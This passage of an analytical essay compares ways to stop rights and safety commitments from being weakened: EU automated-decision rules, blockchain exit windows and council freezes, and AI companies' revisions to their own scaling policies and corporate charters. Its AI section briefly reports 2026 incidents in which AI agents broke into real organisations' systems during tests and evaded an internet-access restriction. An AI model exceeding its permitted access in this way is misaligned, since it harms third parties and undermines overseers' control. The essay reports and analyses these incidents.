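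California's agency says its definition is consistent with this approach, but the comparison makes the California rule look somewhat better than it is. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a person at the bank formally makes the final decision.

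No clause restricts how Article 22 can be amended. The GDPR is an ordinary EU law, so the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can change it on a proposal from the Commission. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The new article would say when a business may rely on solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a business treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

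Supporters call this a clarification, and the list of permitted grounds would stay much the same. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that it moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change to the necessity test seems the more serious of the two. It is hard to see why automating a decision is necessary if a person could make it just as well, and a customer can make that argument under the present text.

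Opposition has had some effect. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the Council's first compromise text dropped the rewrite of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists changes on research, cookies and data breaches but none to Article 22, which suggests but does not confirm that the rewrite stayed out. Talks on the final text can start only once the Parliament has adopted its own position, and the Commission's version could return during those talks.

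The Court of Justice can strike down an EU law that violates the Charter of Fundamental Rights, as it did with a law that made telecoms companies retain their customers' data. But the Charter's article on personal data guarantees fair processing, access, correction and an independent supervisor, and doesn't mention automated decisions. A challenger would therefore have to argue that a weakened Article 22 made processing unfair or limited the right to data protection disproportionately. A modest change to the necessity test could easily survive that argument, so for now Article 22 depends mainly on votes in the Parliament and the Council.

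## Blockchain governance: delays that let objectors leave before a rule changes

California's amendment clause is meant to stop lawmakers from weakening a right. Some blockchain systems instead let a majority change the rules, but delay each change until people who object have had time to leave with their property.

A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what, kept by many computers so that no single operator can alter it. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs programs called smart contracts. A smart contract can hold people's assets and release them on conditions written in its code, for example by returning a deposit to whoever made it. It runs without anyone's approval, but for many contracts someone can replace the code. This may be a small group of keyholders, often called a security council, or a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote with tokens that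 anyone can buy.

Developers want the power to replace a project's code so that they can fix mistakes. But whoever has that power can also delete the part that lets users withdraw, or send users' assets elsewhere. The IPTF, an Ethereum Foundation group that works on privacy for institutions, points out that an escape hatch guarantees nothing if the operator can remove it through an upgrade. It cites *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which found that 86 per cent of 129 projects built on top of Ethereum allowed instant upgrades, which give users no time to leave.

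A timelock delays an approved change, but it protects users only if the delay is longer than the time they need to withdraw. The difference is called the exit window. If a withdrawal takes seven days, a thirteen-day timelock gives users six days to notice the change and decide whether to leave. With a five-day timelock, the change would take effect before they could finish withdrawing.

### Leaving with a share of the treasury

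The Moloch DAO, founded in 2019 to fund work on Ethereum, made leaving a basic right of membership. Members pooled ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on grants. Under its original contract, a vote lasted seven days, and the decision took effect after a grace period of seven more. During the grace period, a member could "ragequit" by destroying their shares and taking the same fraction of the treasury, regardless of how the vote had gone. A member with 5 of 100 shares in a fund of 1,000 ether could leave with 50 ether.

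This removes most of the profit from robbing a minority. If the holders of 60 shares voted to pay themselves the whole treasury, the holders of the other 40 could take out 400 ether first, and the majority would get only the 600 it already owned. Members who had voted for a proposal had to stay until it was carried out, so they could not approve an expensive grant and leave others to pay for it. A proposal also failed automatically if fewer than a third of the shares remained after departures.

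The arrangement works only if the group's assets can be divided exactly, as ether can. A group whose main asset was a building or a body of research could not give each departing member a fair piece of it.

### Exit windows in L2BEAT's stages

Many people use Ethereum through a rollup, a cheaper network that processes transactions itself and reports the results to Ethereum. Their assets stay in a contract on Ethereum, and they rely on that contract to get them back. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025) grades rollups by how far users must trust the people in charge. L2BEAT is an independent research group, and its requirements for leaving include these:

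| Stage | Minimum time to leave before an unwanted upgrade | Emergency powers of the security council |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No limit |
| 1 | 7 days, unless the council makes the upgrade | May upgrade at once if 75 per cent of members agree |
| 2 | 30 days, even if a DAO approved the upgrade | May act only on errors detected on the blockchain itself |

The software can detect errors such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. For Stages 1 and 2, L2BEAT expects a council to have at least eight members from a range of organisations and to publish their names or pseudonyms. If one company controls several seats, L2BEAT counts them as one, which guards against a council that looks large but answers to a single employer.

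L2BEAT cannot force anyone to comply, but projects care about their grade. In mid-2025, according to Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin praised six networks that had upgraded to meet stricter Stage 1 requirements. L2BEAT had announced the requirements six months in advance.

L2BEAT has also relaxed a requirement. When a rollup reports its results, other people have a limited time, called the challenge period, to prove the report false before anyone can withdraw assets based on it. In April 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* cut the minimum challenge period from seven days to five for Stage 1 and left it at seven for Stage 2. L2BEAT reasoned that seven days are necessary only if most of the operators who approve Ethereum's transactions join an attack, and that users of a Stage 1 rollup already accept a more likely danger, a council that can change the code instantly.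 Of the five days, it allowed one for outbidding an attacker who bribes operators to ignore a challenge and four for network failures.

The rollup Base has made the same cut for its ordinary withdrawals. Base's *Faster Withdrawals* says the cut frees money sooner and lowers fees. Users can now leave faster, but anyone trying to catch a false report has less time, so the change both raises and lowers protection. L2BEAT published its reasons, but nobody outside L2BEAT had to accept them. It had also let Arbitrum One, a large rollup, keep its Stage 1 grade with a challenge period of six days and eight hours, partly because the reduction in the required period was under discussion. Overlooking a breach because the rule may soon change gives projects a reason to argue for a lower standard instead of meeting the present one.

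Some rollups satisfy Stage 1 by relying on their council to help blocked users withdraw. On Starknet, if the company running the network blocks a withdrawal, three of the council's twelve members can in principle process it instead. In its *Stage 1 requirements update*, L2BEAT doubts that they could run the necessary equipment in time, and notes that nobody has specified how a blocked user would contact them. It proposed requiring withdrawals to work even if the council never acts again. A counterproposal would keep this requirement for Stage 2, because meeting it means a rollup must survive without any governance. L2BEAT's version is closer to a real exit right, since a user who must first persuade three council members still needs somebody's consent to leave.

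### Lido's dual governance

Lido faces a sharper conflict of interest. To earn rewards for helping to secure Ethereum, people must stake ether, which means locking it up as a deposit. Lido does this for them and gives them a token called stETH, which they can later exchange for ether. But holders of a different token, LDO, set Lido's rules. They could change the code that controls other people's deposits, and the depositors had no vote. Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance* describes the remedy that LDO holders were voting on in June 2025, which lets stETH holders delay or block LDO holders' decisions. It has been in force since that year.

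A fixed timelock would have suited Lido badly, because the time needed to withdraw staked ether varies with how many people are leaving. Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance* therefore makes the delay depend on how many depositors object. They object by locking their stETH in an escrow contract, which holds the tokens while the dispute lasts. With the values in Lido's *Dual Governance*, which Lido repeated in its user guide in January 2026, the delay works like this:

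| Share of all stETH in escrow | Delay before a decision can take effect |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 3 days |
| 1% | 5 days |
| 5.5% | 25 days |
| 10% | 45 days, then a block until the objectors have left |

Between 1 and 10 per cent, the delay increases linearly with the share. For a share of *s* per cent, the delay is 5 + 40 × (*s* − 1) ÷ 9 days.

Suppose LDO holders approve an upgrade and submit it on day 0. On day 2, depositors with 5.5 per cent of all stETH lock their tokens. The delay is now 25 days from day 2, so the upgrade cannot take effect before day 27. If more depositors join on day 20 and bring the share to 8 per cent, the delay grows to about 36 days and ends on day 38. Some short closing periods follow. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software by mathematical proof, showed that these periods are bounded, so a delay cannot last indefinitely unless the objectors reach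 the level that triggers a block.

If at least 10 per cent of stETH is still in escrow when the 45 days run out, a "rage quit" begins, and no decision covered by the mechanism can take effect until the contract has turned all the escrowed tokens back into ether. Before a rage quit begins, the governors can cancel the proposal and the objectors can take their tokens back, so the delay also gives the two sides time to bargain. The software builds in the relationship Hirschman described between exit and voice, in which the threat of leaving strengthens the objectors' voice.

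Supporting an objection can delay a depositor's exit. According to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*, depositors who have already asked to withdraw can put their claims in escrow to support the objection, but if a rage quit follows, those claims stay locked for a further 60 to 180 days. A depositor who only wants to leave can use the normal queue. Most individuals also hold too little to reach the thresholds for a formal objection on their own. When Lido held about $33 billion, the figure in the title of Runtime Verification's article, the 1 per cent threshold was $330 million and the 10 per cent threshold was $3.3 billion. A small depositor who objects alone gets three days' notice.

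A very large depositor, however, could trigger repeated rage quits and stop Lido from governing itself. As a precaution, Lido widened the range within which the DAO can set the minimum time tokens must stay in escrow. The minimum is set at five hours, but the DAO could raise it to as much as 48 days without replacing the whole mechanism. A longer minimum would hinder an attacker but also deter honest objectors.

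The power to reassign Lido's protected permissions is itself subject to the delay, which blocks the two-step route of abolishing the delay and then taking the deposits. But the design also let two emergency committees, acting together, disable dual governance, so the protection depended partly on who sat on those committees.

### When a repair cannot wait

A delay that gives users time to leave also gives attackers time to exploit flaws. If developers publicly proposed to fix a flaw in thirty days, thieves could learn of it and empty the contract before the fix took effect. Arbitrum One's DAO governs by token votes, but a security council can act faster in an emergency. Nine of the council's twelve members can upgrade the contracts at once, while seven can do so only after a delay, according to Arbitrum DAO. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) records that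 on 13 October 2025 the council finished an urgent repair about two hours after hearing of the problem.

In May 2026, a flaw in the Arbitrum DAO's timelock contract would have let anyone send a message that cut the link carrying the DAO's decisions to Ethereum, leaving the DAO unable to carry out major changes. The Security Council blocked any such message less than three days after learning of the flaw. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) notes that an attacker's message would have had to wait in a queue for seven days, during which the council could have stopped it. The delay and the council's emergency power worked well together here because the delay also applied to attackers.

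The hardest test came a month earlier, after thieves stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a staking service. Some of the stolen funds, 30,766 ether worth some $71 million, sat at an address on Arbitrum One. On the night of 20 April, the security council added a function to a core contract that let it send a transaction as if it were the owner of that address. It moved the ether to a frozen address and restored the original code, all in a single operation, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) reported that nine members voted for the action, exactly the number required. One of them, Griff Green, described long technical, ethical and political debates beforehand.

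Few people minded that a thief lost the money, but several users on the foundation's forum reasonably objected that no published rule defined when the council could do this, and that the same technique would work on anyone's assets. The council used the technique again on 30 October 2026, after thieves robbed the exchange Binance, and froze 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens (Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*). The owners of the stolen assets probably benefited in both cases, but an exit window does not protect users against a body that can move assets without giving them time to leave.

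L2BEAT's Stage 2 rules would have barred the council from carrying out the April rescue. Arbitrum's own software had no fault, so there was no error on the blockchain for the council to correct, and a thirty-day wait would have let the thief leave with everyone else. A community that guarantees exit will sometimes lose a chance to recover stolen money. Whether it should accept that loss depends on which danger is greater. If a young system has a 5 per cent chance each year of a flaw that only a council could repair in time, and a 1 per cent chance that the council abuses its power, its users are safer with the council until years of testing have cut the first figure below the second. L2BEAT makes the same general point and warns that a team can easily build a Stage 2 rollup that is very unsafe.

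### Limits on emergency powers

Requiring more council members to agree makes abuse harder, but it also makes a rescue easier to block. L2BEAT's *Stages update* gives the example of OP Mainnet, a rollup whose thirteen-member council needed ten votes to act. The foundation behind the rollup could switch off the public system for disputing false reports, as it did when a bug appeared in 2024. If it had then filed a false report to steal users' assets, only the council could have stopped it. The foundation could have blocked the council by bribing four members to do nothing, or just one member if all thirteen votes had been required.

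A time limit avoids this problem because nobody has to act for the power to end. In Stage 1, L2BEAT lets a small group pause withdrawals only if the pause expires and the group must wait before imposing another. Lido similarly lets three members of a six-person committee pause certain contracts for eleven days. Lido chose that length to leave time for a vote, a second vote if too few people take part in the first, and one extra day. The contracts then restart automatically unless LDO holders vote to extend the pause.

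Arbitrum's freezes have no such expiry. The council took the Binance assets in one operation, but returning them requires a forum discussion, two votes and a wait of about 18 days, a process Binance estimates at about 49 days in total (品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026)). Courts can add to the delay. When the DAO backed releasing the Kelp funds in May with 90.96 per cent support, a restraining order was already blocking the release (The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026)). People with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, which investigators had linked to the theft, were claiming the money. The Defiant later reported that the court had let a vote on the transfer go ahead. Anyone whose assets were frozen by mistake would face the same slow process, so an emergency freeze should lapse after a fixed time unless the DAO or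 a court confirms it.

### What carries over to AI

These mechanisms work because ether is worth the same wherever its owner moves it, and because the contract pays out without approval from the people in charge. These conditions do not always hold, even on blockchains. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, can freeze those tokens wherever they are, and owners cannot withdraw assets tied up in some specialised contracts through an escape hatch.

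The nearest equivalent in AI is a business that builds its products on one company's model. A provider could promise ninety days' notice before weakening its privacy terms, keep the old terms in force until then, and let customers export their data and settings. The notice period would have to be longer than it realistically takes to move to a competitor, just as a timelock has to be longer than a withdrawal takes. Lido's sliding delay could also be useful. For instance, a proposed cut in safety testing could have to wait longer if more of the company's safety staff objected. But no smart contract controls the company's computers, so somebody would have to enforce the delay.

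Most people affected by AI are not customers. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software has no account to close, and someone at risk from a weapon that a model helped design cannot leave before the model's developer relaxes its tripwire. A delay helps these people only if a regulator, a court or someone inside the company can use the time to stop the change.

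## Anthropic's commitment to pause: a tripwire its author could remove

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. This was probably the best-known tripwire in the AI industry, and it mainly protected people who had no way to leave. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise, as its own rules allowed.

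### The promise and the rule for changing it

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an early set of the if-then commitments that Karnofsky later described. The policy named capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that reached a threshold needed stricter protection against misuse and theft, and if the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to wait. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm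 unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Under the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board of directors had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. Version 2.0 added that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would propose changes. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps this procedure. No version requires a supermajority, a waiting period or any outsider's consent, and a change that weakens the policy needs the same approval as one that strengthens it. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to publish a new text before the text took effect, but version 3.0 allows publication on the same day.

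The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, records eight revisions in under three years. Their main effects were these:

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter or clearer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests every six months instead of three; reaching the autonomy threshold now only prompts more testing | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
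| 2.1 (March 2025) | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No pause regardless of what rivals do | Regular risk reports and published safety goals |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | None intended | Confirms that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
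| 3.2 (April 2026) | None | The Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Threshold for novel weapons requires a more capable model | The same threshold covers somewhat less deadly weapons |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Threshold for automated research excludes steady progress; fewer staff see full risk reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has cut material from a public report |

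Most of the early changes had a plausible technical reason. In its notes on each version, Anthropic (2026) explains that testing every three months had led to rushed work, and admits that it had finished its latest round three days late. The timing of version 2.2 is more awkward, because Anthropic stopped covering sophisticated insiders in its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first had to apply that standard. Its reason was that few employees could steal a model and that theft mattered little to the threats in question. That may be right, but if relaxations could apply only to later models, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard first.

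### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

Version 3.0 of the policy dropped Anthropic's promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take by itself from more demanding ones that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic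 must delay until it matches their safety. Neither situation covers a close race with at least one careless rival, when pausing would be hardest for Anthropic and the danger to everyone else would be greatest.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals with target dates, and a risk report every three to six months. Missing a goal doesn't break the policy, but Anthropic grades its progress publicly. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways past its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met that goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

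Three passages in the policy resemble non-regression clauses:

- Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making its Roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them".
- If it departs from the safeguards described in a risk report, it must report notable changes and should try hard to ensure that lasting ones do not significantly increase risk.
- It will "maintain equally or more robust measures over time" in place of its current ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop people with basic scientific training from making known types of weapon.

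The second is close to the Belgian standstill obligation, except that the company judges its own case. The third is a true non-regression clause, but it protects the safeguards' overall strength and lets Anthropic change the details. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also loosened biology safeguards on a public model in 2026. An outsider would need to know what replaced those safeguards to tell whether protection had fallen.

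The policy also requires both the board and the Trust to approve the risk report if the argument that rivals would go ahead anyway plays a major part in a decision to proceed. But the board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy, so it could delete this requirement and then approve the report without the Trust. The same two-step removal worked in Portugal and El Salvador.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

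Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful firms set the pace, and that developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

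In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also reviewed how the policy had worked. It credited the old commitments with forcing the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests before launching new models, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies. But it said the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time it ended.

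Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and a single company might not be able to implement the safeguards for later thresholds on its own. The RAND research institute had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

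These are good reasons to doubt that the old promise would have survived a hard test, but weaker reasons for removing it when Anthropic did. Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful firm stops while reckless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pause and added an exception for that case. A footnote in version 2.0 already made a similar exception, saying the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

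OpenAI had written such an exception into its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

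OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it has confirmed that a rival is behaving dangerously, whereas Anthropic has to delay only when it has strong evidence that it is well ahead or that all its rivals are careful. A company seldom knows much about its competitors' unreleased models, so in most cases OpenAI's rule would keep the safeguards and Anthropic's would require no delay. This makes OpenAI's exception the better model for a tripwire, although OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions hold and can rewrite the framework.

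### Whether others had relied on the promise

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on the old policy when making important decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that breaking them made it harder for governments and other AI companies to trust such commitments in future. In a second post, he advises readers to treat the new policy as a plan of action, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

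*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more sympathetic. It favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep, but warns that other firms may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, advocated the rewrite and answered critics online. In one reply, he said he had never expected if-then commitments to work mainly through voluntary pauses. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that his earlier writing had presented them as a route to government policy and had generally discussed escape clauses. That fairly describes his own hopes, but it doesn't account for what Anthropic had published. His 2024 definition also included delaying development if necessary, and readers could reasonably take "a public commitment not to train or deploy" literally. They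 had some warning, because the same policy let the board change it.

Karnofsky also argued that critics should judge each revision on its merits and not presume that change is bad. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of his post, he wrote that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons". He thinks a general fear of revising safety policies discourages companies from admitting mistakes. Judging revisions on their merits is a sound principle, and the Belgian standstill test rests on much the same idea. But independent judges apply that test, whereas Anthropic's own board approves changes to the policy that restricts the company, and nobody outside can reject its reasons.

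### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

A company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has an incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Even honest people interpreting the tests may resolve doubtful cases in the company's favour. The old policy carried this risk. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy.

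Milder consequences should make it easier to admit that a model is dangerous, which is a point in favour of the new policy. But crossing the research threshold still has consequences. It makes a model "highly capable", which can trigger the duty to delay, and it makes an outside review compulsory if the public risk report omits important information. Anthropic then redefined two of its thresholds before publishing its next major risk report in August 2026.

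The first concerned novel chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a team of experts with moderate resources, to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since version 3.3, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts in developing weapons about as destructive as COVID-19 or worse. The new wording requires more capability from the model but less destructiveness from the weapon, so a model could meet either version of the threshold without meeting the other.

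The Next Web reports that, according to the August report, Anthropic's models may significantly help relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold. That conclusion would have been harder to defend under the old wording, although Anthropic could still have argued that the weapons would not be destructive enough.

The second threshold concerned AI that automates AI research. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, because doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. If computing power and the efficiency with which developers use it each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

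Anthropic's threshold now requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly explain much of the increase, and further acceleration must look likely. A model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold.

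Version 3.4 added that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend does not particularly indicate. This makes sense as a definition of runaway improvement, but it also means that AI could do most of the company's research without crossing this part of the threshold, as long as progress did not accelerate.

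According to The Next Web, the August report described Anthropic's research as significantly faster than before but not yet twice as fast. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its own analysis after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the difference. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also concluded that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

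Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed, judging by the policy and her colleagues' findings. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes her statement and gives the uncertainty range around METR's estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The lower end would be well below the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

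The disagreement shows why a tripwire needs a judge with no stake in whether it has been crossed. METR saw much of the relevant data but had no power to declare the threshold crossed, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could tell the public. The Trust had been able to demand an outside review of the risk reports since April but had not done so when The Next Web published its article.

### Pauses that no tripwire required

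Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026 although no capability threshold required them to. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After another agent evaded a restriction on internet access on 20 September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

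Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but says the company needs to slow down. He presented the delay as a precaution rather than a response to an incident, and said Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. The company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to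 put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models.

These pauses are evidence that an AI company can stop without a binding rule. They also dealt with dangers that a capability threshold could easily miss, since a badly configured test can cause harm at almost any level of capability. Companies will need discretion to stop for reasons nobody wrote down in advance.

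But the companies chose when to begin, how much to stop and what counted as ready to resume. Most of these pauses also came after a model had broken out of its limits. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. It adds that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and that it released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

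*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose roughly 7 per cent when Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. The blog post notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay itself. Still, investors clearly did not regard six weeks as a serious loss. A binding tripwire matters most when a company would lose its lead or a large part of its income by stopping, and pauses that sacrifice little are poor evidence of what it would do then.

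According to Amodei, Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Rivals could not have planned around that decision, because no published rule specified when Anthropic would stop or for how long. A binding tripwire would have given them a reason to make the same promise, because they would have known that Anthropic could not quietly drop its own.

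### The voluntary pledges of late 2026

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. He wants lawmakers to require every leading developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's version exempts work on alignment and security, and the company decides which research qualifies. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, but nothing stops the company from shortening it.

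Joint pledges could reduce companies' fear of pausing alone. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so no court could stop a signatory from withdrawing. The Dumfries House Principles, another pledge from late 2026, are also voluntary.

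Withdrawing from a joint pledge may at least be more embarrassing than revising a company policy, because the other signatories can object. That gives companies some reason to stay, but that reason would be weakest in the situation Anthropic described in February, when a rival has already broken ranks and each remaining company can say it is only following.

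## OpenAI and Anthropic: safety duties written into company structure

Anthropic's board could drop the promise to pause because it was company policy, which the board controlled. To make a safety duty last longer, a company can write it into its charter or let outsiders choose its directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this, and OpenAI has also made promises to two state attorneys general.

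### How a company binds itself

Both companies have Delaware charters, which are their founding documents and the nearest thing they have to constitutions. To amend a charter, the directors must propose a change and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it, so neither the directors nor the stockholders can act alone.

The simplest way to entrench a duty is to state a purpose in the charter. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that directors of a PBC may pursue profit, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose together. This leaves them wide discretion, since almost any decision balances the three in some way. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and in a private company they need at least 2 per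 cent of the shares. A company can also give up PBC status easily. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the charter requires more.

A special class of shares gives stronger protection. It can carry the right to elect directors or veto certain decisions, without any claim on profits. In 2018, for example, the search engine Ecosia gave a foundation a share that lets it veto any sale of the company. Under Delaware law, a company normally cannot weaken the special rights of a class unless that class agrees, much like the minority vetoes in North Macedonia's constitution. A charter can also require a supermajority for some changes. Delaware law then requires the same supermajority to remove that requirement, so a smaller majority cannot first repeal it and then make the change, as Parliament can under New Zealand's Electoral Act.

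These devices all leave enforcement to shareholders or board members. If a company instead makes a promise to a public official, someone without a stake in the company can enforce it.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed ending the charity's control of the business, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Both officials supervise charities and could have sued to stop charitable assets from passing to investors.

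On 28 October 2025 they let a revised plan go ahead. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation's special shares let it appoint and remove the company's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, published the terms on which she would not object. Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. On ordinary principles of company and charity law, the main safeguards can be changed and enforced as follows:

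| Safeguard | Who could change it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not profit | The directors and stockholders, by amending the charter | The foundation, by removing directors |
| The foundation appoints and removes the directors | The directors and stockholders, with the foundation's consent | The foundation, or an attorney general if it gave up control improperly |
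| A safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allow it | The foundation's board | The foundation's board, or an attorney general |
| The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board | The foundation's board | An attorney general |

OpenAI must give the Delaware attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. The notice gives her time to prepare a lawsuit but no power to veto the changes.

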